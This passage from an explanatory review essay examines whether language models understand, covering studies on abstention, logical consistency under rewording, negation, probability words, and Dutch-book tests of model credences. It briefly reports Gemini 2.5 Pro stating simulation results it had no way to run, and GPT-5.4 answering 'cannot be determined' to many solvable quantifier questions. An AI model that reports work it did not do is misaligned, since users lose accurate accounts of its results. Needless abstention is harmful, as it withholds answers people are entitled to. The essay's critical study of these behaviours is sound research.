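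Training one of the models to abstain didn't fully solve the problem either. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered about 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered at least 93%. Its abstention depended on wording, much as the output of a heuristic would.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a 2026 case study in which Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models a stated threshold. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

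### The same question, ten times

Cicek's remark about memorising comes from *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), which took 719 hypotheses from articles in nine business journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. The study repeated each question ten times in the same words, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%.

Cicek emphasises how often ChatGPT contradicted itself, and SciTechDaily reports that its answers were consistent in only about 73% of cases. But that figure is the share of hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got right all ten times. It got another 13.9% wrong all ten times, so it gave the same verdict every time for 86.8%. Of the hypotheses it got wrong at least once, it got about half wrong every time.

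A tendency to answer "true" explains the steady errors. When the published study had not supported the hypothesis, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time, so it must have answered "true" to most of these. Its overall accuracy of 80% is then possible only if at least 76% of the 719 hypotheses were supported, which means a program that always printed "true" would have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues adjust for guessing by comparing the model with a coin toss, which makes its performance look better than it was.

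They also infer that ChatGPT struggles with conditional reasoning, because it did worst on hypotheses about when one factor changes the effect of another. But a bias towards answering "true" would produce the same pattern if journals more often report that such hypotheses failed. The study didn't test how well business researchers would do, and even an expert can't deduce an experiment's outcome from its hypothesis. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT uses a heuristic, but they do little to show that it understands nothing about business.

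Everyday questions with clear answers are a better test. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 of them, many similar to the car wash question. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model has to say whether to walk or sail there. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gave the right answer in 80.3% of attempts, but it answered only 74.0% of the questions correctly every time. GPT-4o Mini scored 39.7% and 24.0%. Across the eight models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 6 to 16 percentage points.

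The size of that gap depends on the number of attempts, because an occasional slip is more likely to appear in ten attempts than in three. Tang reports ten attempts per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three attempts per question. The accuracy figures fit three attempts, since each corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 300. Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but made no formal comparison with human performance.

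Tang treats varying answers as a sign of unreliable reasoning, but they can also mean that two cues are nearly balanced, as when a short distance favours walking and a broken boat favours sailing. On three of the questions, no model ever answered correctly. Repeating those questions would show no variation in the answers, yet they are the most likely to reveal a heuristic that the models share.

### Which guesses count against understanding?

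People can also be sincerely wrong about what they know. Some patients with memory disorders confabulate, meaning they produce false memories and believe them. A patient may describe a train trip that never happened and still understand what trains and tickets are for. The patient's check on whether a memory is real has failed. A model that produces a false birthday without any internal sign of doubt may lack a similar check, but that would not show how well it understands anything else.

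So noticing ignorance and understanding a subject can occur separately, but they are related. Someone who understands how boiling works knows which facts an answer depends on, and can tell when one is missing. Suppose someone asks a model how hot boiling water is in a kitchen without saying where the kitchen is. A model that understood the subject could answer that it depends on the air pressure. If it confidently answers 100 °C, it may have assumed a kitchen at sea level, which is reasonable if it states that assumption when asked. Excessive caution is no better, since a model that still answers "cannot be determined" after being told that the kitchen is in La Paz has also missed the connection between altitude and boiling point.

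Researchers can test whether incentives are behind a confident answer by changing the scoring. Suppose a model gives 100 °C as the boiling point of water in La Paz when errors carry no penalty, but expresses doubt when an error loses 3 points. The model then had a sign of doubt that the original scoring discouraged it from showing. If it still gives 100 °C under the penalty, researchers can ask it separately whether altitude lowers the boiling point. A model that answers no lacks the fact or has learned a false one. A model that answers yes but still gives 100 °C for La Paz every time has the fact but isn't drawing the conclusion it supports. Only this last pattern is direct evidence of missing understanding, and the evidence would be just as strong if the model gave its answer hesitantly.

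## Do models reach the same conclusion when a question is reworded logically?

Suppose a model says that water boils below 100 °C in La Paz, but later answers yes when asked whether that is false. The two answers are logically inconsistent because they cannot both be true. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends this idea to long series of questions by treating each answer as a commitment that must be compatible with all the earlier ones.

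Researchers usually test one logical relation at a time. The table gives an example of each of the main ones.

| Relation | Example | Consistency requires |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Does water boil below 100 °C in La Paz?" / "In La Paz, is water's boiling point under 100 °C?" | The same answer |
| Negation | "Is it true that water boils below 100 °C in La Paz?" / "Is it false that it does?" | Opposite answers |
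| Double negation | "Does water boil below 100 °C in La Paz?" / "Is it false that water does not boil below 100 °C in La Paz?" | The same answer |
| Contraposition | "If a kitchen is at sea-level pressure, its water boils at 100 °C" / "If a kitchen's water does not boil at 100 °C, the kitchen is not at sea-level pressure" | Accepting both or neither |
| Transitivity | "La Paz is higher than Denver" and "Denver is higher than Miami" / "La Paz is higher than Miami" | Accepting the last if you accept the other two |
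| Entailment | "Water boils below 90 °C in La Paz" / "Water boils below 100 °C in La Paz" | Accepting the second if you accept the first, but not the reverse |

### Finding errors without an answer key

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using contradictions to test models whose answers are too good for people to grade. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse again, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

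The bail example shows that these checks still need a correct rule. The rule that a longer criminal record should never help a defendant is a reasonable principle about bail, not a law of logic.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and similar models by having them complete sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". The test had 328 phrasings of 38 kinds of fact. The large version of BERT gave the same answer to 61.1% of pairs of paraphrases. It was right 48.1% of the time with a standard phrasing, but it was right with every phrasing for only 29.5% of the facts. A program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

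### Five versions of each question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 families of five questions. One family starts with the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet. The original question adds that it is raining and asks whether the ground is wet. One reworded version asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. Another asks whether the ground is not wet, so the right answer changes to no. A third asks whether the ground is "made wet", which changes only the grammar. The contrapositive version instead changes the rule to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

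The models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". Gu and Chen call a family of five questions consistent only if the model answers all of them correctly, so their main measure uses an answer key.

| Model | Original question | All five | Contrapositive | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
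| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

The last two columns seem to show how often a model's answer to the reworded question was consistent with its answer to the original, whether or not the answers were right. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored 95.4% on double negation, although it got at least 38 of those 350 questions wrong.

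Reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini much more consistent, but left GPT-5.4's overall consistency unchanged because a large gain on one type of question offset a large loss on another. On questions with nested negations, such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 50% to 94%. On questions with quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20%. With the quantifier questions excluded, reasoning raised its overall consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

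Whenever GPT-5.4 got a quantifier question wrong, it had answered "cannot be determined". With high reasoning, it gave that answer to 119 of the 250 questions, compared with 5 without reasoning. Gu and Chen think the model became too cautious. It may also have followed a different convention. In everyday speech, "all the guests were late" implies that some guests were late, but in modern logic it doesn't, because there might have been no guests. If some of the benchmark's questions depend on this difference, a model that reasoned for longer could reject the expected answer on technical grounds.

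A model that answered "cannot be determined" to all five questions in a family would count as inconsistent without contradicting itself. Such cases explain only a little of the fall. GPT-5.4 gave that answer to 38 of the 50 double negations about quantifiers but to only 5 of the 50 contrapositive versions (calculated by subtraction). At least 33 families therefore got both a definite answer and "cannot be determined", so at most 34% could have been free of contradiction.

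### How much of the gap is contradiction?

GPT-5.4-mini's fall from 98.9% to 60.3% looks large partly because one error fails a whole family of five questions. The model answered about 90% of all 1,750 questions correctly. If it had a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found the same effect when models judged the quality of texts. Their judgments broke transitivity only about 1% to 4% of the time, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one violation.

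Multiplying GPT-5.4-mini's rates for the four main rewordings gives a similar result:

0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57.

Some families have an easier version instead of the contrapositive one. Accounting for this raises the prediction to about 60%, almost exactly the observed figure. The errors were spread across the families roughly as they would be if the failure rate depended only on the kind of wording and not on the subject of the question.

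It could have turned out otherwise. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show that if a model's accuracy is *A* on one wording and *B* on another, the share of questions it gets right both ways can be anywhere from

max(0, *A* + *B* − 1) to min(*A*, *B*).

By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency could have been from about 52% to 77%. A figure near 77% would have meant that most of the errors fell in the same families, as we would expect if the model couldn't make certain inferences however they were worded.

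The contrapositive versions, on which GPT-5.4-mini did worst, also require a different inference from the original questions, even though the rules are logically equivalent. In the original question about rain, the model is told that the rule's condition is true and only has to state the conclusion, which is modus ponens. In the contrapositive version, the rule is that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. The model is told that it is raining, which makes the rule's conclusion false, and has to infer that the condition is false too. This is modus tollens, which people also find harder. Someone who understands "if" should manage both inferences, so the errors do count against the model, but they are better evidence of difficulty with modus tollens than of sensitivity to wording.

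Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tried to separate the effect of wording from the effects of difficulty and chance. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B multi-step logic problems, then rewrote the rules in equivalent forms. For example, "if A, then B" can become "either not A, or B". Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, about 20 percentage points more than when the models answered the original questions again.

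To check whether the rewritten problems were simply harder, Liu and colleagues compared different rewritten versions with each other. Qwen's answers differed 19.2% of the time between two rewritten versions, compared with 2.6% when it answered the same question twice. For o3, 12.5% of the answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. If one version had been much harder, nearly all the changes would have gone in the same direction.

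These results rule out random slips as the main cause, since the models usually repeated an answer when the wording stayed the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognise logical equivalence. But each rewriting could make different problems harder, which would also produce changes in both directions. Wording was also not the only source of error. Qwen got 66.9% of the problems right in one of the two versions. If its errors in the two versions had been unrelated, at least 33% of its answers would have changed, so it must have got many problems wrong in both.

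### Which city is not the capital of Spain?

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, two of the three newest models in these studies. They used pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid answers the second question. When a model had answered the first question correctly, it repeated that answer to the second 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

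When "not" was added to a question, models repeated their original answer more often if they were more confident in it. We would expect the reverse from understanding, because the better you know the capital of Spain, the easier it should be to avoid naming it. Yoon and colleagues examined the inner workings of four open models and found that "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favourite alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer is strong enough, the model still gives it. This works like a heuristic, since whether the model excludes Madrid depends on the relative strength of the two answers.

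However, few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and someone who saw the question might assume "not" was a typing error. Yoon and colleagues compare the mechanism with published accounts of how people process negation, but this comparison doesn't measure how often people would answer "Madrid".

Newer models can handle much harder negations when the task is clearly a logic problem. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models sets of rules that refer to each other in a circle through "not". For example, suppose Ann will come unless Bob comes, and Bob will come unless Ann comes. Exactly one of them will come, but the rules don't determine which. On 120 problems with circular rules, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a definite answer when every relevant way of resolving the circle led to the same one, and otherwise answered "cannot be determined". They used that answer far more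 systematically than GPT-5.4 did on CRTBench.

### Probably, might and must

Words such as "probably" also follow logical rules. If Savir must be at the party, then he is probably there, but if he might be there, it doesn't follow that he probably is. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 such questions, with reasoning turned off where possible.

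Many models answered mostly "yes" or mostly "no", whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where the right answer is yes and one for questions where it is no. A model that always answers yes scores 0, and one that answers at random scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.642) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.570). Qwen3-0.6B answered 54.8% of all questions correctly but scored only 0.095 because it nearly always answered yes.

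The low scores for the best models have a lot to do with ambiguous English. When asked whether it was "incorrect" or "invalid" to draw a conclusion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time. With "not correct" or "not valid" instead, its accuracy fell to 17.5%, which is so far below chance that the model must have been reading the question differently. "Is it not valid to conclude that Savir might come?" can be a rhetorical question, to which "yes" means that the conclusion is valid. By that reading, Sonnet was right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than with "incorrect" or "invalid". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and left these extra questions out of the main score, but they kept similar ones that begin "Does it not follow that".

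On questions without negation, the lower of the two accuracies was 98% for Gemma 4 31B and 87% for Opus 4.7, but only 10 models scored above 50%. The strongest models seem to understand these words reasonably well, while many of the smaller ones do little more than favor one answer.

Some of the rewordings also change what it is sensible to conclude. If Savir will probably come to the party and Ashwin will probably come, it doesn't follow that they will probably both come. Sonnet rejected this inference 96.5% of the time, but only 56.5% of the time when the premises were that Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. Hasan and colleagues treat the two inferences as logically the same. But someone who gives a presentation at an event has to attend it, so it is sensible to conclude that Savir will probably do both.

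A similar problem affects *Flip It and Reverse It* (Smith, 2026), which tested four models on everyday decisions by reordering the options and by swapping premise and conclusion. The models were fully consistent in 46% to 66% of cases, and more often when the link between premise and conclusion was more likely. Smith takes this as a sign that models represent unusual situations less coherently. But the swap relies on contraposition, which is reliable only for strict rules. For example, an American is probably not a member of Congress, but it doesn't follow that a member of Congress is probably not American. A model that reasoned correctly would therefore also give less consistent answers when the link was less likely.

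### Rankings and queues

Transitivity can test consistency on questions that have no agreed answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of cruelty or an act of disloyalty. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, no ranking of the three fits its answers. Each model compared the wrongs in 12 sets without reasoning first. The models' preferred answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets of answers, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12. Reversing the order of the two options made 8 of 30 sets gain or lose a ranking. In all, 26 of the 30 either gave a different ranking or broke transitivity in different places.

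This is the closest any of these studies comes to a human comparison, because earlier research with a similar design found that people's moral choices were transitive. However, researchers have to combine many answers to estimate how likely a person is to make each choice. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models also became transitive, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. So the people may have been less consistent than their combined answers suggest.

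Jiang and Zhai tested transitivity with queues. A model reads shuffled statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", covering each pair of neighbours in a line of up to 1,024 people, and must say which of two people is in front. An equivalent version puts some statements in the form "Bob is behind Amy". Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time. With high reasoning effort, it did so 99.4% of the time, and nearly all its answers were right.

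A model could get a perfect score here without using transitivity. Jiang and Zhai point out that the question is always about the people at the two ends of the line. The person at the front appears in only one statement, so a model can answer by finding that statement, without connecting it to the others. This shortcut works for a line of any length and whichever way round the statement is written.

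A model can be highly consistent even when its answers are no better than guesses. Jiang and Zhai also tested entailment by asking models whether a conclusion followed from a list of rules. One version wrote the rules as "if a and b, then c", and the other as "c holds whenever a and b hold". With 4 rules, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to both versions 91.5% of the time and was right about 94% of the time. With 128 rules, its two answers still agreed 88% of the time, but only half of its answers were right.

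## Can bets against a model's probabilities measure understanding?

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure a model is. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that water boils below 90 °C in La Paz and, in another chat, a 60% chance that it boils below 100 °C. These probabilities are inconsistent because water that boils below 90 °C also boils below 100 °C, so the second should be at least as high as the first. A test of yes-or-no answers could miss this, since the model might answer yes to both questions.

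A bettor could exploit this mistake. Each credence, the probability a model assigns to a statement, can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. The bettor sells the model a ticket on "below 90 °C" for 70p, buys one from it on "below 100 °C" for 60p, and keeps the 10p difference. If the water boils below 90 °C, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it boils at 95 °C, only the bettor's ticket pays. If it boils at 100 °C, neither does. The bettor gains at least 10p in every case. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

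In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences in a finite set of events allow no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. Such credences are called coherent. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* why both directions matter for testing models. Any Dutch book exposes an error, and if no Dutch book exists, no other test based on the rules of probability can find an error in the same answers. Researchers need to know how the events are related, but not which of them happen.

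### Measuring the profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the arbitrage profit, the most that a bettor can guarantee per ticket:

max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), where Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

*p*ᵢ is the model's credence in event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome *j*. The formula finds the bets that give the bettor the largest profit in the worst outcome. Without the limit on the number of tickets, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. The bettor in La Paz used two tickets to make 10p, so the arbitrage profit there is 0.05.

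In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model estimated where a share's return would fall the next day. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the whole. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the guaranteed profit is

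(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 ≈ 0.0111.

This is also the distance between the model's credences and the nearest coherent ones. Raising each part's credence by 0.0111 and lowering the whole's by 0.0111 would make the credences coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

### Fourteen questions about one share

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a share and a date. Each model saw the share's last 60 daily returns, but not the company's name, and estimated the probabilities of 14 events the next day, each in a separate session.

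The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about 100 times as much. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the same average squared error that ConfidenceBench used) between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that the coherent models understood shares better. Daily returns are very hard to predict, and a program that took all its answers from one bell curve would be perfectly coherent and probably fairly accurate. Incoherence also harms accuracy directly, because for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens.

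Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B because it was the most coherent model. The arbitrage profit from betting against it rose when they added questions about combined events, such as the returns of two shares on the same day. Adding questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared different sets of eight questions. The more closely linked sets still gave larger profits.

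Irrelevant notes had a bigger effect, and some raised the profit about tenfold. One note mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and another that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one giving a gut feeling of "around 70%". Optimism could be evidence about a share, but a model that used it should still give coherent answers. Perhaps the gut feeling pulled every answer towards 70%, even for an event and its opposite, whose probabilities have to add up to 100%.

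Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce.

### One chat or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with forecasts of political, economic and other events. They looked for Dutch books against three models in 30 scenarios. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they found Dutch books more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, they found Dutch books in 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in only one scenario for Gemma 4 31B.

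Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep the same set of beliefs from one chat to the next. Consistent probabilities within a chat are weak evidence of understanding, since a model that has just written 60% for an event can subtract to get the probability of its opposite. Separate chats are a harder test, because the answers can agree only if they come from something the model has already learned.

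Coherence at one moment also doesn't show whether a model can revise its credences. Under Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its old probability for each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. Each model received the starting probabilities of eight types of protein and a mathematical description of how each type behaves in experiments. It then chose experiments and received their results.

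Without reasoning, the models updated badly. They ended up giving the correct type a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a program that chose its own experiments and followed Bayes' rule exactly. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. A harder version required a simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported simulation results even though it had no way to run one. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and also matched the program.

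Understanding includes revising several conclusions together when the evidence changes, and reasoning models can evidently do this when the prompt contains all the necessary numbers. A cook in La Paz wouldn't give the model those numbers, so it would have to account for air pressure without being told that it mattered.

### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used bets to judge forecasts before anyone could know the outcome. One of their ten checks is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, should equal the probability of both. Their measure gives extra weight to errors near certainty. For a credence of *p* in a statement and *q* in its negation, the guaranteed profit is

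−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Credences of 50% and 60% in a statement and its negation give a profit of 0.010, while credences of 89% and 1% give 0.057, although each pair's sum is ten points away from 100%. Andrews and Sarkar's formula gives 0.05 for both pairs. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, did at least as badly as the 50% and 60% pair on more than half of the negation checks.

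Models with fewer violations usually forecast better, though this varied by check. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between violations and the Brier score was 0.92 for the conditional rule above and 0.60 for negation. On questions generated from news articles, the correlations were 0.71 and −0.36, so models that broke the negation rule more were, if anything, slightly better forecasters.

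Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them more consistent. For each question, their program asked related ones and adjusted the answers until a bettor could not profit from inconsistencies among them. The forecasts became more consistent on the enforced rules, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly by answering 50% to every question. Part of the original correlation between consistency and accuracy probably arose because more capable models are better at both.

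### Understanding as resistance to a bettor

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes a definition that would quantify the inferential standard of understanding. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (*k*, ε) if no bettor can guarantee a profit of more than ε per ticket by betting against its probabilities on combinations of at most *k* logically linked statements. A larger *k* and a smaller ε mean greater understanding. The degree also depends on which inference rules and which ways of asking a question the tester includes.

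With *k* = 2, a bettor can combine a statement with its negation, or two versions of the same question. With *k* = 3, a bettor can also exploit failures of transitivity, such as inconsistent comparisons of the altitudes of three cities.

Some errors appear only with a larger *k*. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 40% chance of winning an election that only one can win. No two of these credences conflict, but a bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate collects 0.4 and pays out at most a third, for a profit of at least about 0.067.

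Dragonevskiy limits the bettor because checking full coherence is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. A hundred statements have about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false, and working out which are logically possible may be very hard. The same statements form only 161,700 groups of three, which a computer can check one at a time.

Dragonevskiy infers that any system with limited computing power can understand only by degrees, but this doesn't follow. Checking an arbitrary set of credences for coherence is hard, but a system can be coherent without checking. If it answered every question from one complete description of a possible world, it would never contradict itself, even if the description were mostly false.

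Dragonevskiy treats coherence as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, noting that a bettor could not exploit a flat-earther whose credences were coherent but false. Even then, the requirement should tolerate some incoherence, because people often give incoherent probabilities about subjects they understand.

### When authors disagree

Dragonevskiy also argues that a perfect predictor of text would be incoherent. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who says that altitude affects the boiling point of water, and half from an author who denies it. The first author writes formally 70% of the time and casually otherwise, while the second does the reverse. A formal passage then has a 70% chance of coming from the first author. A model that predicts this text perfectly will have a credence of 0.7 in the effect when asked formally, and 0.3 when asked casually.

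In general, the two credences are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ measures how closely style is tied to author. Here ρ is 0.4, so the formal price is 0.7 and the casual price is 0.3. A bettor can buy a ticket at the casual price and sell one at the formal price, earning 0.4 whether or not altitude matters.

Dragonevskiy's theorem gives the guaranteed profit as ρ, but earning ρ takes two tickets, and the paper's definition allows a total of one. With half a ticket each way, the profit is ρ/2, or 0.2. The distance measure also gives 0.2, because the nearest coherent credences are both 0.5, and each of the model's credences is 0.2 away from that. The error does not affect the argument, and the paper's experiments use the halved figure.

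Style is evidence about the author in the training text, so the model in this example is not wrong about that text. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's style is not evidence about boiling water. More text would not help, because this kind of training never compares a model's answers to the same question asked in two styles.

The theorem applies only to pure text predictors. Developers train chatbots further, which could make the effect smaller or larger. A model's answers can also legitimately differ between contexts. Andrews recommends giving a model a single role, such as weather forecaster, for each set of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

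### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy ran five experiments, all on open models with at most 7 billion parameters. The plan was to abandon the project if every model's median profit was below 0.05. In the first experiment, all four models had a median profit of 0.024 or less, which met that condition.

Dragonevskiy accepted that result but kept analysing the data, because the median did not show large errors of particular kinds. For example, when the same question was asked in Russian with a yes-or-no answer and in English with a true-or-false answer, betting on the difference earned an average of 0.15 against Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.064 against the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profit against it was 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for comparisons of river lengths. These bets can earn at most 0.5, so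 the model must often have been nearly certain of two answers that could not both be right. This evidence is weaker than the planned test because Dragonevskiy chose what to examine after seeing the data.

In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions and penalised it for any profit a bettor could make from negations or differences in format. On new questions, the median profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on facts alone. But two of the four training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy found that collapsed models could give 50% to everything, or give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts, and a bettor can make no profit in either case.

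Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate credences about known facts. Eight of ten runs met the standard for stability, and the median profit from negations was 0.0015. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% after training on facts alone.

Another experiment replaced the programmed bettor with a small network that had to discover which bets were profitable. The network learned to place 75% of its stakes on Dutch books, up from about 50%, and training against it worked about as well as training against the programmed bettor. The original method transferred less well to Qwen2.5-7B, where one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts. Later runs with different settings avoided this collapse, but there were only four.

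The last experiment separated the effects of the two penalties. The accuracy penalty alone reduced the median profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit on differences in format, so the improvement on format came from the bettor. The combined method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family.

Dragonevskiy also re-examined the untrained models and found that Qwen2.5-7B had assigned probabilities close to 0% or 100% on most questions. A bettor can't exploit a model that is certain of a consistent set of answers, even if the answers are false, so part of Qwen2.5-7B's apparent coherence was just extreme confidence.

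These experiments come from a single author and need repeating on larger models. They show that training can make a small model's credences agree, but they give little evidence that this made it reason better. After training with both penalties, the models' credences about chains of comparisons became more coherent, even though the bettor had not used such chains. But accuracy on questions that required a chain was 91%, compared with 94% after training on facts alone.

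### Do the numbers express beliefs?

All these measures assume that researchers can measure a model's credences. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tried two methods on Qwen3.8-27B. They asked the model whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not, so the two credences should have added to 1. When they used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its next word, the total differed from 1 by 0.293 on average and was usually too low. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the total differed from 1 by 0.122 on average and was too high on average. A bettor would often have needed to make opposite bets against the same model, depending on the method. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how researchers obtain the numbers.

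Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that a language model's probabilities cannot behave like credences. A model divides its probability among all the sentences it could write, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1. That is true of the probability that a model writes a sentence, but not of the probability it gives when it answers a yes-or-no question or writes "70%".

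Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models do have them, current methods may not measure them correctly.

One test compares the probabilities a model states with the decisions it makes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models information about patients. In one session, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used in its decision, someone who already knew that probability should not be able to predict whether the patient had the condition any better by also seeing the decision.

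A statistical test found that the decision carried information beyond the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Knowing the decision reduced the error of such predictions by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A small reduction could appear even if both answers came from the same belief, because rounding the stated probability removes some information. Yamin and colleagues also found that the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not necessarily the most coherent. They add that passing the test would not prove that a model held the belief.

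Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Gemma 2 9B recommended flights to users whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. The first copy had trained on the recommendations of a program that follows Bayes' rule, and the second on the users' actual choices. The first agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the second 69%.

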